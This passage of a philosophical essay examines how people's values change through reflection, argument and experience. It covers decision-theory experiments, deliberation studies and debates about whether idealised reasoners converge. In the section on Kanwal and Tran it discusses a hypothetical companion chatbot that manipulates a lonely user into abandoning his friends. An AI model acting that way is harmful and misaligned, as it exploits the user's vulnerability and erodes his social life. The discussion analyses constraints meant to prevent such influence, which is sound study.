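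Many values develop more slowly than those that come with parenthood, and for these Agnes Callard offers an answer in *Aspiration* (2018). A student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects there is something in classical music she can't yet hear. She knows that her reasons are incomplete. At first she may need to promise herself a treat to sit through a whole symphony, but she isn't doing it for the treat. If the class goes well, she comes to love the music for its own sake and better understands what she was looking for. Callard thinks people can act rationally on such a partial grasp of a value, and that we acquire many of our values this way.

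This makes approval in advance more plausible. The student can't approve of the mature love of music, since she doesn't yet know what it is, but she can approve of moving towards it and check along the way whether she is starting to hear more. It also helps with the strict reading of stepwise ratification, because she foresees and wants the change in her values. It doesn't help the contemptuous man, who has no suspicion that he is missing anything. A recruit to a cult may also glimpse something, work hard to understand it, and feel at every stage that he understands more. Callard explains how someone can reasonably set out towards a value they only partly grasp, but the recruit also needs to know whether the value he is pursuing is worth acquiring.

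### A theorem about thinking first

A classic result in decision theory is that, under fairly broad conditions, free information about the world can't lower a rational person's expected utility. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a similar result for learning about one's own values. They model this learning as "refinement", in which a person distinguishes different ways of carrying out an option they had thought of as a single thing.

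Suppose a woman values a Saturday of volunteering at 10, but hasn't considered whether to teach or fundraise. She expects that if she thought about it, she would value one at 14 and the other at 6, though she can't yet tell which. If she signs up without thinking, she is equally likely to get either, so the average value is 10. If she thinks first, she can choose the one worth 14, so thinking gains her 4.

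The proof generalises this example. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will place on the two versions after thinking, and let q be the probability that the option, if she took it unrefined, would turn out to be the version worth u₁. The theorem needs two main assumptions:

- Her present valuation of the option equals the value she expects to give it after thinking, so U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]. London and Mohseni call this the refinement reflection principle.
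- She thinks there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

The larger of two different numbers is greater than their weighted average if both have some weight. So picking the better version has a higher expected value than the option as she first saw it. If that option was already her best, thinking first is better in expectation than acting at once.

This assumes that thinking has no downside. If it does have one, and each round is expected to help less than the one before, she should continue as long as the next round's expected benefit is at least as large as its downside. Suppose successive rounds have benefits of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and each has a downside of 0.8. She should stop after three, for a net gain of 4.6.

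Refinement can also settle a conflict between two values without weighing one against the other. Suppose a doctor is torn between telling a patient the truth, which is honest, and keeping quiet, which seems kinder. There are several ways to tell him. She could do it bluntly in a corridor, or sit down with him and his daughter and leave plenty of time for questions. If she finds that the second way is kinder than silence as well as more honest, she doesn't need to decide how much kindness would justify keeping the truth from him. London and Mohseni show that refinement has some chance of revealing an option like this, unless the person's beliefs already rule it out. They also describe an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind, so the quarrel can end without either of them having to want anything new.

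In all these examples, people learn what their existing commitments imply about particular options. London and Mohseni say that their results do not cover the kind of transformation Paul describes. The first assumption also excludes many changes that people can foresee. Fred does not value gravel now but knows that the pill would make him adore it, so his present valuation differs from the one he expects to have. The theorem therefore gives him no reason to take the pill. But it also gives the contemptuous man no reason to make friends if he does not already value his neighbours' company and predicts that friendship would make him value it.

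A more serious difficulty is that random changes can satisfy both assumptions. Suppose the woman's friend is a hypnotist who offers to toss a coin and make her love teaching and dislike fundraising, or the reverse. She would again have one option worth 14 and one worth 6, without knowing which in advance, and the average would still be 10. The mathematical case for hypnosis would therefore be as strong as the case for an afternoon's thought. London and Mohseni can reply that hypnosis does not clarify a commitment she already has. That is a good reason not to count it as refinement, but it comes from their description of refinement and not from the two assumptions. The theorem is a good argument for thinking before acting, provided that we can already tell clarifying our values from changing them.

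### Contentment at the end

AI systems influence what their users come to want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this is unavoidable, so they propose limits on it. One limit, which they call reflective endorsement, requires the user's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events to stay below a fixed tolerance. The user is dissatisfied to the extent that, given their preferences at the end, they would prefer some readily available change in what happened.

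Imagine a man who sees his friends every week and starts to use a companion chatbot. The chatbot learns when he is lonely and is always charming then. Ten weeks later he has stopped seeing his friends, talks to the chatbot every evening, and is perfectly content. He would change nothing given his final preferences, so his dissatisfaction is zero and the constraint is satisfied. But his contentment comes from the process it is supposed to justify, as Fred's approval of the pill does.

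Kanwal and Tran do not rely on this constraint alone. They add four others, and some of them could rule the case out.

The inner coherence constraint limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and general values. If the man still thought of himself as a loyal friend while ignoring his friends' calls, that conflict would count against the chatbot. The conflict would disappear if the chatbot also changed how he saw himself, so a thorough manipulation may satisfy this constraint better than a partial one.

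Epistemic integrity forbids the AI from making the user's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape his preferences. This would rule out a chatbot that falsely told him his friends were tired of him, but not one that was just very good company. Empowerment requires the AI to protect the user's future options, particularly while his preferences are uncertain or in conflict. Losing all his friends would reduce those options. But Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this requirement, and it matters less as the AI becomes surer of what he wants. The AI could become surer because the manipulation has worked.

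The constraint best suited to the case is bounded influence, which compares the user's expected preferences with those he would have had under a baseline, such as not using the chatbot. Suppose we measure his withdrawal from his friends on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the chatbot it would have stayed at 0, but with the chatbot it rises by 0.1 a week. The constraint limits the sum of the gaps between the two paths. If that limit is 3, the chatbot exceeds it in week eight, when the sum 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.8 reaches 3.6. The constraint also limits the gap at any one time. If that limit is 0.15, the chatbot exceeds it in week two. Kanwal and Tran describe this second limit as one on speed, but their formula compares him with the baseline at each moment, so it also limits how far his preferences can move from the baseline, even slowly.

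So the other constraints can exclude the contented man, but only if someone chooses the numbers and the baseline well. With a budget of 6 and a maximum gap of 1, the same chatbot would pass. It might also pass if the baseline were an equally absorbing rival chatbot. Kanwal and Tran leave these choices open and note that the right baseline for a teaching system might be a human tutor. The formula also has a gap because it compares averages. A system that tossed a coin and pushed a moderate user towards one political extreme or the other would leave his expected position unchanged. Measuring each possible outcome's distance from the baseline and then averaging those distances would fix this.

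A limit on influence doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A chatbot that gradually introduced the contemptuous man to his neighbours could use up the same influence budget as one that cut a man off from his friends. Kanwal and Tran recognise this, and say that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person's existing preferences involve things like discrimination or addiction. They conclude that we can't fully define alignment without deciding which changes in preferences count as improvements.

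### A hundred small steps

Even if a person approves each step carefully, small risks can accumulate. Suppose each step has a 0.99 probability of being sound, and a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. The probability that a hundred steps are all sound is then 0.99^100, or about 0.37. To raise this to 0.9, each step would need a probability of about 0.999.

This is the probability of making no mistakes. A person might make several mistakes and still end up with good values, because later steps can correct earlier ones. But errors can also compound. If one step makes someone a little more gullible, they are more likely to approve the next bad step, so their chance of ending up with good values could be lower than calculated.

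The calculation also assumes that a person can approve a step and still be wrong. Someone who holds that approval alone makes a step acceptable must reject this assumption, and can dismiss the 0.37 as meaningless. But they would then have to accept the gang member's last step as well as his first, as long as he approved each one. Most defenders of small steps will want to say that he went wrong somewhere. They are therefore treating approval as evidence that a step is sound, and still need to explain what makes a step sound.

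A person's values can also change a lot without an obvious mistake at any step. Suppose a politician's concern for people outside her party starts at 100, and each year she accepts a compromise that reduces it by 5%. Each year's loss seems small to the person she has become by then. After fifty years her concern is down to about 8, a change she would have rejected with horror at the start.

One reply is to let earlier selves veto later changes. If the politician's original self could block any change that took her concern below 50, she would have to stop after thirteen steps. This works well against gradual decline, but it gives the original self a great deal of power, and the original self may be the one with the prejudice. Requiring every self to agree is even stricter. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule of this kind from Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI's policy must be at least as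 good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences in the model. Doing nothing always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often select it.

A milder veto would apply only when the earlier self understood the change and still objected. The contemptuous man would then have to hear why his later self likes the neighbours before he could refuse. But he may understand and refuse anyway. And when a change is too complicated for the earlier self to understand, as with galaxy Joe, this veto offers no protection.

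Another reply is to make steps reversible. In the example of a hundred steps, a block of ten has a probability of about 0.90 of being sound. Suppose the person reviews each finished block and starts it again if anything has gone wrong. If the reviews never miss a mistake, the person will eventually complete all ten blocks soundly, and will need only about 111 steps on average. Mistakes then do little lasting harm, as long as somebody notices them and wants to go back. But a person whose values have changed for the worse may not want to reverse the change. A guard who has hardened over ten years could ask for a transfer and spend a year recovering his old sympathy, but he may now think that sympathy is foolish. It would be safer to arrange the review beforehand and give the decision to someone the change hasn't affected, such as a trusted friend or, in thought experiments like Christiano's,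 a saved copy of the earlier self.

People could also reflect several times in parallel. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines a ghostly version of himself that can observe anything in space and time, make copies of itself and eventually build a civilisation. When one copy tries something that might derail its thinking, many others supervise. He says he would be strongly inclined to defer to the ghosts early on, but that his confidence would weaken as they became harder to understand.

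Parallel reflection would help a great deal if the copies made their mistakes independently. If three copies vote on every step and each is wrong 1% of the time, the majority will be wrong on a given step only about 0.03% of the time. The probability that all hundred steps are sound then rises from 0.37 to about 0.97. But copies of one person share an upbringing, blind spots and vanities. If half of each copy's errors are ones that all three would make together, the probability falls to about 0.60. Reflecting alongside people from very different backgrounds would reduce the shared errors, but it would also give other people a vote on what she comes to value.

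## Do people change their values when they learn more and think longer?

Brandt's treatment can show an intrinsic desire to be irrational only if people change at least some of their values when they learn more and think longer. Yudkowsky's proposal also depends on such change. If learning never changed what people ultimately wanted, his AI would find that they had the same hatreds as today and better plans for acting on them. Railton's definition would still work if values never changed this way, since an informed self with exactly Lonnie's ends could still tell him to drink water. But it would then give advice only about means, and a follower of Hume could accept all of it. The answer also matters to critics, because galaxy Joe is worrying only if learning can move a person's values far from where they started.

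An experiment can show that people changed their minds without showing that their values changed, because the choices and opinions researchers record depend on beliefs as well as values. A man who reads about battery cages and stops buying eggs from caged hens may have begun to care about hens, or he may always have cared and assumed that they lived in a field. We could tell the difference if someone had asked him beforehand whether he would mind buying eggs from hens that couldn't spread their wings. If he said he would, then the article changed a belief, but if he said he wouldn't and he minds now, it probably changed a value.

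### Two choices between gambles

The cleanest experiments on reconsidered choices use gambles with stated odds and prizes, so participants have all the facts. They test whether people revise their choices after noticing that those choices break a general rule.

One such rule is the independence axiom of decision theory. If you prefer one gamble to another, the axiom requires you to keep that preference when someone adds the same chance of the same other outcome to both. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) discusses a well-known pair of choices that tests it. People usually choose 3,000 in cash for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000, but they usually choose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000.

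The second choice is the first with a draw added beforehand that gives you a one-in-four chance of playing. If you get to play, you receive either the certain 3,000 or the 80% chance of 4,000. Before the draw, these options are therefore a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of 4,000.

Let u be the value you place on each prize, with winning nothing worth 0. Choosing a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 means u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so you should also prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. No values for the two prizes can make both of the usual choices, the certain 3,000 and the 20% chance of 4,000, the best ones.

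The usual choices can still be defended. Someone who gambles on the 4,000 in the first choice and loses will know that they could have had 3,000 for certain. In the second choice, they would probably have won nothing whichever gamble they took. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* shows that the usual choices no longer break the axiom if an outcome includes what the person would have got from the other option. On this reading, people who make the usual choices haven't made a mistake, because they care about regret as well as money.

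The statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory included a closely related rule, broke that rule when the economist Maurice Allais showed him some gambles in 1952. Savage then laid the gambles out as a hundred numbered lottery tickets and saw that most of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took. He changed one of his choices and said he had corrected an error. *On rereading Savage* (2021) treats this as a sign that people can use axioms to correct their preferences, but also asks whether we should change our preferences or our axioms when the two conflict.

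### Reading the arguments

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky wanted to know whether other people would follow Savage. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), they asked people to choose between gambles like Allais's, showed each person an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. People who had broken the rule read Savage's case for keeping it, and those who had kept it read Allais's case for breaking it. Afterwards, more people broke the rule in Allais's way than made any other pair of choices.

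Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, note that Slovic and Tversky had only 29 participants and used imaginary prizes, but that later experiments with real payments support their finding. In one of these, 60 of 147 participants broke the rule before reading an argument and 61 did so afterwards. Although the total barely changed, 32 people stopped breaking the rule and 33 started.

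Just over half of those who read Savage's argument switched to following the rule, and more than a third of those who read Allais's argument switched to breaking it in the way he defended. If everyone had read only Savage's argument, it would have looked as though reflection leads people to accept the rule. But Allais's argument was persuasive too, so people's conclusions depended partly on which argument they read.

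Nobody in these experiments learned anything new about the odds or the prizes. Some people may have changed their view of how much certainty or regret should count, which is closer to a value than to a belief about how to get what they want. Others may just have followed the last argument they read. Since participants chose again in the same session, we can't tell how long the changes lasted.

### When people call their own choices mistakes

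Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people judge their choices by rules they had accepted. They first offered 110 participants, mostly students, a set of rules that could choose between gambles on their behalf. Six were standard axioms and six were deliberately absurd opposites, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C instead of A. On average, participants accepted the standard axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

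The participants then made 33 choices designed to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Whenever someone broke an axiom they had accepted, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the axiom and the choices together, and let them change either, both or neither. Real payments depended on the answers throughout.

In 47% of 468 such conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the axiom. They gave up the axiom in 13% and left the conflict as it was in 37%. In the remaining 3%, they did both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. People changed their choices less often when the conflict was with the independence axiom. They did so in 34% of those conflicts, gave up the axiom in 16%, and left the conflict as it was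 in 47%.

In an online version with 500 people, those who had accepted the independence axiom and then broken it changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts. The rate was also 31% for the axiom's absurd opposite. Hardly anyone could have discovered on reflection that they really believed the absurd rule, so some people must have been confused, or just tidying up when a screen showed them an inconsistency. That can't explain all of the laboratory results, though. When people there resolved a conflict, they favoured the axiom in 79% of cases if it was a standard one, but in only 36% if it was absurd.

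Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six. One is transitivity, which the traveller with the three cities breaks. The other requires someone who picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and fish to also pick soup when the fish has run out. They found no such evidence for independence or the other three axioms. They suggest that people may not see that they have broken a more complicated rule, even when someone points it out.

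Herweg and colleagues think the absurd rules may also have made the standard ones look better than they are. They left the absurd rules out, used gambles in which people might have a reason to break an axiom, and let everyone revisit all their choices. One of their examples is this choice:

| Gamble | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
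| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. A person who cares only about money should take the first. But in the last column, someone who took the first gamble gets nothing and sees that the second would have paid €30. A person who dreads that outcome might choose the second gamble and still want it after someone explains the axiom.

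Herweg and colleagues count a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person later changes their choices and ends up accepting the axiom, and as intentional if the person keeps violating the axiom and ends up rejecting it. About 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional. But they had chosen gambles that give people a reason to violate the axioms, so the share may well be lower for other choices.

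None of these experiments shows anyone acquiring a new ultimate aim. People who changed a choice to make their preferences transitive presumably wanted money just as much as before, and those who knowingly broke an axiom to avoid regret may have cared about regret all along. Reflection helped some people act on their values more consistently, and perhaps made others more certain that they disagreed with the axiom.

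### A second look after a few weeks

People's choices can become more consistent without anyone explaining a rule to them. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people made the same kinds of choices over five rounds and came to violate several axioms less often. The share who violated the independence axiom fell from 32% to 25%, one of the smallest improvements. If practice had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear by chance about 6% of the time.

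Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested whether reconsidered choices last. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments, presenting the same investments in different ways. For example, a student might see an investment first as two rounds of chance, each with even odds, and later as a single round with the overall odds worked out. Whenever the answers didn't match, the student could change one, both or neither. The researchers invited 275 of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 came.

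The students who came back committed 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies at the start of the first session and 8.4% at the end of the second. They became less consistent between the sessions, but were still more consistent at the start of the second than at the start of the first. The researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already matched. Students made 1.9% of these pairs inconsistent, whereas they made 46% of the mismatched pairs consistent, so they were not changing answers just because they were asked about them.

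Benjamin and colleagues also compared each student's answers across the two sessions. Initial answers matched 68.1% of the time and reconsidered answers 72.2% of the time. Reflection seems to have made the students' answers slightly more consistent, which is weak evidence that it was uncovering something stable.

One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students accepted a different amount of risk depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment. This happened in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Like the people who knowingly choose the second gamble to avoid regret, these students may have thought that what they had given up mattered.

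When the students revised inconsistent answers, 45.7% of their explanations were that they had made a mistake at first, and another 38.4% were "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues take the second explanation to mean that thinking helped the students understand their preferences better, but the preferences themselves may have changed. The list of possible explanations had no option for students who felt they had discovered what they had wanted all along, so they would have chosen the same answer as students whose preferences had changed.

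Even if we take the students at their word, they changed what they wanted from a pension, not necessarily what they valued more generally. Someone can become more willing to risk a fall in income and still want the money for the same things, such as a house by the sea or help for her children. There was no evidence of a systematic change in average risk aversion, though the estimate was imprecise.

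### A weekend of political discussion

Choices between gambles involve little that people care about deeply. Political discussion is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. In 2019, researchers brought several hundred registered American voters, chosen to represent the country, to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend called "America in One Room". The voters read briefing papers with arguments on both sides, talked in small groups with a moderator, and questioned experts and politicians. The researchers surveyed them before and after the weekend, along with a similar group who had stayed at home.

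Supporters of the two parties moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most. Many Republicans became less keen on harsh immigration measures, and many Democrats on some expensive new programmes. The people who stayed at home did not move in the same way, so that week's news can't explain these changes.

Most of the questions were about policies, and people usually support a policy as a means to something else. Suppose a voter came to Dallas wanting to deport everyone in the country illegally, because he thought they took jobs from people like his brother. If the briefing persuaded him that deportation would close the factory where his brother works, he might stop supporting the policy out of the same loyalty. Another voter might stop supporting it because an evening with an immigrant family had made her care what happened to them, and the survey would record the same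 change for both voters.

The participants also felt more warmly towards supporters of the other party. This looks more like a change in values, but it may have come from a corrected belief. People who expect their opponents to be cruel or stupid can warm to them after learning otherwise, without changing how they judge cruelty or stupidity.

The researchers surveyed both groups again about a year later. The participants still differed from those who had stayed at home in how they intended to vote and how they said they had voted. The researchers thought this was because the weekend had made people more engaged in politics. So a few days of discussion can affect behaviour for a long time, but a different vote doesn't show that a voter's ultimate aims have changed. A person who follows the news more closely may have a better idea of which candidate will do what she wants.

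The design also doesn't separate the effect of learning facts from the effect of spending a weekend with strangers who treated participants well. This matters little for testing Yudkowsky's whole proposal, because he wants his AI to model both, but it matters more for Brandt, who would exclude the influence of a moderator's charm.

### A class on eating meat

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradley Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether moral argument changes what people do. They randomly assigned students in large philosophy courses to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and joined a discussion of less than an hour. The researchers later asked for the students' opinions and obtained records of what some of them bought at campus restaurants.

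Students who had studied the ethics of eating meat were more likely to say that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. They also bought meat less often than before, while the charity group's purchases stayed about the same. A test with food vouchers found no clear effect, but few students used the vouchers. Campus purchase records are better evidence than asking students what they eat, because students may tell a philosophy teacher what the teacher wants to hear. But the records don't cover food bought elsewhere, and a student who avoided meat on campus could have eaten more of it at home.

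In a later study by some of the same researchers, all the students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and half also watched footage from factory farms. Opinions changed about as much among students who didn't see the footage as among those who did. Meat purchases fell again, compared with those of students who had not taken the class.

Rachels's argument starts from the claim that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, which most students already accept. He then argues that meat production causes a great deal of pain and that people can eat well without it. A student who is persuaded has not gained a new value. She has applied one she already held to eating meat, and so corrects herself by her own standard, as the father did when he noticed why he was punishing his son.

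Some students may have changed more than this. A student who accepted that causing pain is wrong, but had thought only of people and pets, might have come to think that the pain of chickens matters in itself. That could be a new value or the correction of an oversight in the old one. The researchers could not tell, because they asked about the conclusion, not how much weight each student gave to a chicken's pain before and after the class.

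The records covered too short a time to show whether the effect lasted for years. Andrew Jalil and colleagues followed purchases for longer after a different lesson, a talk on how meat affects the climate and people's health. Three years later, students who had heard the talk were still buying less meat than those who hadn't. The most natural explanation is that the talk changed their beliefs about how to achieve their goals rather than their values, since most students already wanted to stay healthy and avoid damaging the climate.

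Even a lasting effect would not show that an argument was good. A skilful speaker or a persuasive AI system might use a bad argument to get students to eat more meat. But these studies refute the claim that moral argument does not influence what people do.

### Changes that nobody asked for

People may also give a different answer a week later without having learned or discussed anything. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients who needed the same kidney and asked which patient should get it. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited, how many children depended on them, how much they drank before falling ill, and whether they had committed violent crimes.

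Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions spread over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who started, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and the results cover only them. People who keep returning and pay attention may well be more consistent than those who drop out.

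When people saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Their answers were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and much less consistent when each patient had several advantages. They were also less consistent when people took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes were not purely random, since they depended on how hard people found a case and how they went about deciding it.

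This kind of score can't distinguish learning from inconsistency. Suppose two people each choose between patients A and B ten times, twice in each of five sessions. One chooses A all four times in the first two sessions and B all six times after that. The other also chooses A four times and B six times, but switches back and forth throughout. Both give their more common answer, B, 60% of the time, so they get the same score. But the first person may have changed their mind, while the second seems unable to decide.

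Keswani and colleagues therefore also used all 60 answers from a session to build a simple statistical model of how each person weighed the eight features. They then checked how often a person's models from two sessions would choose the same patient. If someone gave more weight to dependent children in each successive session, their models would choose the same patient less often as the time between sessions grew. Agreement did fall with time, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

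Growing disagreement over time is better evidence of real change than the repeated pairs alone, because a person whose answers were equally random every time would show no such trend. It still isn't proof, because sixty inconsistent answers produce an unreliable model, which can make a person's priorities seem to change when they haven't. People who answered the repeated pairs inconsistently did tend to have unstable models too.

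Dividing the participants at the midpoint of each measure gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Modelled priorities | People |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 |
| Steady | Changing | 49 |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 |
| Unsteady | Changing | 153 |

In both groups, the people with steady answers came to rely on fewer of the patients' features over the sessions. A woman who at first weighed drinking, crimes, children and waiting time might end up looking mostly at years of life gained. An AI would have good reason to follow her later answers if she had worked out what matters most to her, but her earlier ones if she had got tired of reading eight facts about each patient. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which had happened, because participants' choices did not show why they had changed.

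People who finished all five sessions described how they had made their decisions, but not why their decisions had changed. Asking them would help, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because a tired person may mistakenly believe that she has become wiser.

If up to a fifth of answers can differ when nobody has learned anything, a researcher who surveys people before and after a lecture will find many changed answers even if the lecture had no effect. With a control group, the researcher can tell how much of the average shift the lecture caused, but not which people it changed, or whether it changed their beliefs or their values.

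### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would ask people about their beliefs and their values separately, before giving them anything new to think about. For example, researchers could ask participants how much they think caged hens suffer, then how wrong it would be to buy the eggs if the hens suffered slightly, and how wrong if they suffered severely. Asking each question twice in the same session, as Keswani and colleagues did with the kidney patients, would show how much a person's answers vary without new information.

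The researchers would then randomly assign people to five groups. One would learn facts about hens without any moral argument, another would read moral arguments without new facts, and a third would study something unrelated. The other two would read the best arguments on both sides, in opposite orders. Everyone would answer the same questions again that week, after a month and after a year, and the researchers would also track what participants bought.

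Suppose a woman thinks that caged hens suffer slightly. On a scale from 0 to 10, she rates the wrongness of buying their eggs at 2, and says it would be 6 if the hens suffered severely. Later she comes to believe that they do. If she now rates it at 6, her new belief explains the whole change, because 6 is the rating she said she would give. If she rates it at 9, the belief explains four points of the rise, and the other three suggest that she has come to care more about hens.

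Those three points should count as a change in values only if similar shifts are clearly larger and more common in her group than among people who studied something unrelated. If the shifts disappeared within a month in nearly everyone, a follower of Hume could say that learning mostly corrects beliefs about means. If they lasted for a year, Brandt and Yudkowsky would have better evidence that learning and thinking can change people's ends. Yudkowsky would also want the two groups who read the arguments in opposite orders to finish close together. If they finished far apart, they would be like Joe after reading his two books.

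A defender of Brandt might say that the woman always cared this much about severe suffering, but could not picture it when she gave her first answer. To test this, the researchers could take another group to see severely suffering hens before asking any questions. If these people said 9 from the start, the woman's three extra points would probably reflect a better understanding of suffering. If they said 6, and moved to 9 only after reading the moral arguments, it would be more plausible that the arguments had made them care more.

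## Do abler or better trained thinkers agree more about values?

If better reasoning led everyone to the same values, it would matter much less which idealised self we chose. An AI could model Fred after a year of study, or after a century with ten times as many neurons, and reach the same verdict. Yudkowsky's proposal would also apply much more widely, since it calls for action only where people's wishes agree. Agreement wouldn't prove the shared values were right, but it would make many of the choices that trouble critics unimportant.

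Most of the research is about whether abler people hold different views *on average* from everyone else, rather than whether they agree more with each other. Dutch people are taller on average than Italians, but that doesn't make the Dutch more alike in height. Similarly, abler people could lean towards one side in politics and still disagree with each other as much as other people do.

### Why thinking might bring people together, or not

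People are psychologically alike in many ways. Nearly everyone dislikes pain, loves their children and wants some respect from others. People also live in the same world, so their accurate beliefs about it should match. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, grants that many moral disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

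If people share values but mistakes make their opinions differ, correcting the mistakes should bring their opinions closer together. Suppose factual errors account for three quarters of the variance in a town's opinions on euthanasia and are unrelated to people's values. Correcting all the errors would leave a quarter of the variance, which would halve the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

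But mistakes can also hide disagreement. Two councillors support a bypass, one because she wants a quieter village and the other because he thinks it will bring in customers. If he learns that it will take customers away, he will oppose it, and the two will openly disagree for the first time.

The main argument against expecting agreement goes back to Hume. If reasoning only finds means to ends, people who start with different ends will get better at pursuing different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill think present agreement hides these differences, because people with very different moral views all favour health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. With far more powerful technology, the first might aim for a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly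 any desires, which the second would think nearly worthless.

They also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. The comparison assumes that nothing steers the walkers. If both were walking downhill into the same valley, a longer walk would bring them closer. The two sides disagree about whether moral reflection draws people together in this way.

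Past moral progress is the obvious evidence for a valley, since many societies have abandoned slavery and given women more rights. Forethought offers other explanations. Countries and groups often change their values under pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long conflict with the American government, not because someone found a better argument, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they might not survive in an economy that no longer needed human workers.

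The essay's conclusion depends partly on how much agreement it requires. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to aim at the same nearly ideal future. Even two people who both became utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, and so about what to fill the galaxy with. Ruling out torture takes much less agreement, and reflection could lead people to agree on that without agreeing on which future is best.

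### Patience and risk

More intelligent people tend to be more patient. Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray (2008) combined 24 studies and found a correlation of about −0.23 between intelligence and preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. This may reflect differences in skill or circumstances rather than values. Someone may wait because they can work out what 8% interest adds up to over twenty years, or take the money now because they are behind with the rent.

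The evidence on risk is harder to interpret. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues (2010) tested about a thousand German adults and found that those who scored higher on cognitive tests were more willing to gamble. Ola Andersson and colleagues (2016) then showed how mistakes could produce such a result. Researchers often give people a list of ten choices between a safe option and a gamble that improves from row to row. A person who answers at random picks the safe option about five times. That looks cautious if most people would choose it three times after thinking it over, and bold if they would choose it seven times. Andersson and colleagues used lists of both kinds and found that the link between ability and caution changed direction depending on the list. Abler people may simply make fewer mistakes when they fill in the list.

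### Politics within families

Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which people with higher intelligence scores were less likely to hold right-wing attitudes. The correlation was −0.20 overall and −0.30 for authoritarianism. But a child of well-off liberal graduates may do well on tests because of her schooling and get her politics from her parents. Family background could therefore produce a correlation between intelligence scores and politics even if neither affected the other.

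Comparing siblings deals with much of this, because they usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood. If a sister scores higher than her brother and is also more liberal, their parents' politics can't easily explain the difference. Their separate experiences still might, for example if only one had an inspiring teacher.

*Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) therefore also used genetic scores. A polygenic score adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case performance on intelligence tests. The score alone is not enough, because families with high scores may also differ from other families in wealth and education. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that about half of what such scores predict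 about cognitive and educational outcomes comes from differences between families. But which of their parents' variants a child inherits is close to random, so once researchers take the parents' scores into account, the remaining differences in children's scores work much like random assignment in an experiment.

Edwards and colleagues studied more than 300 biological and adoptive families in Minnesota. They had the children's intelligence test scores from about age 15 and asked about their politics when they were in their early thirties. The figures below show how much political views differed, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of difference in intelligence.

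| Comparison | Left-wing views overall | Authoritarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Tested intelligence, siblings compared | 0.26 higher | 0.35 lower |
| Intelligence as predicted by genes, allowing for parents' scores | 0.54 higher | 0.67 lower |

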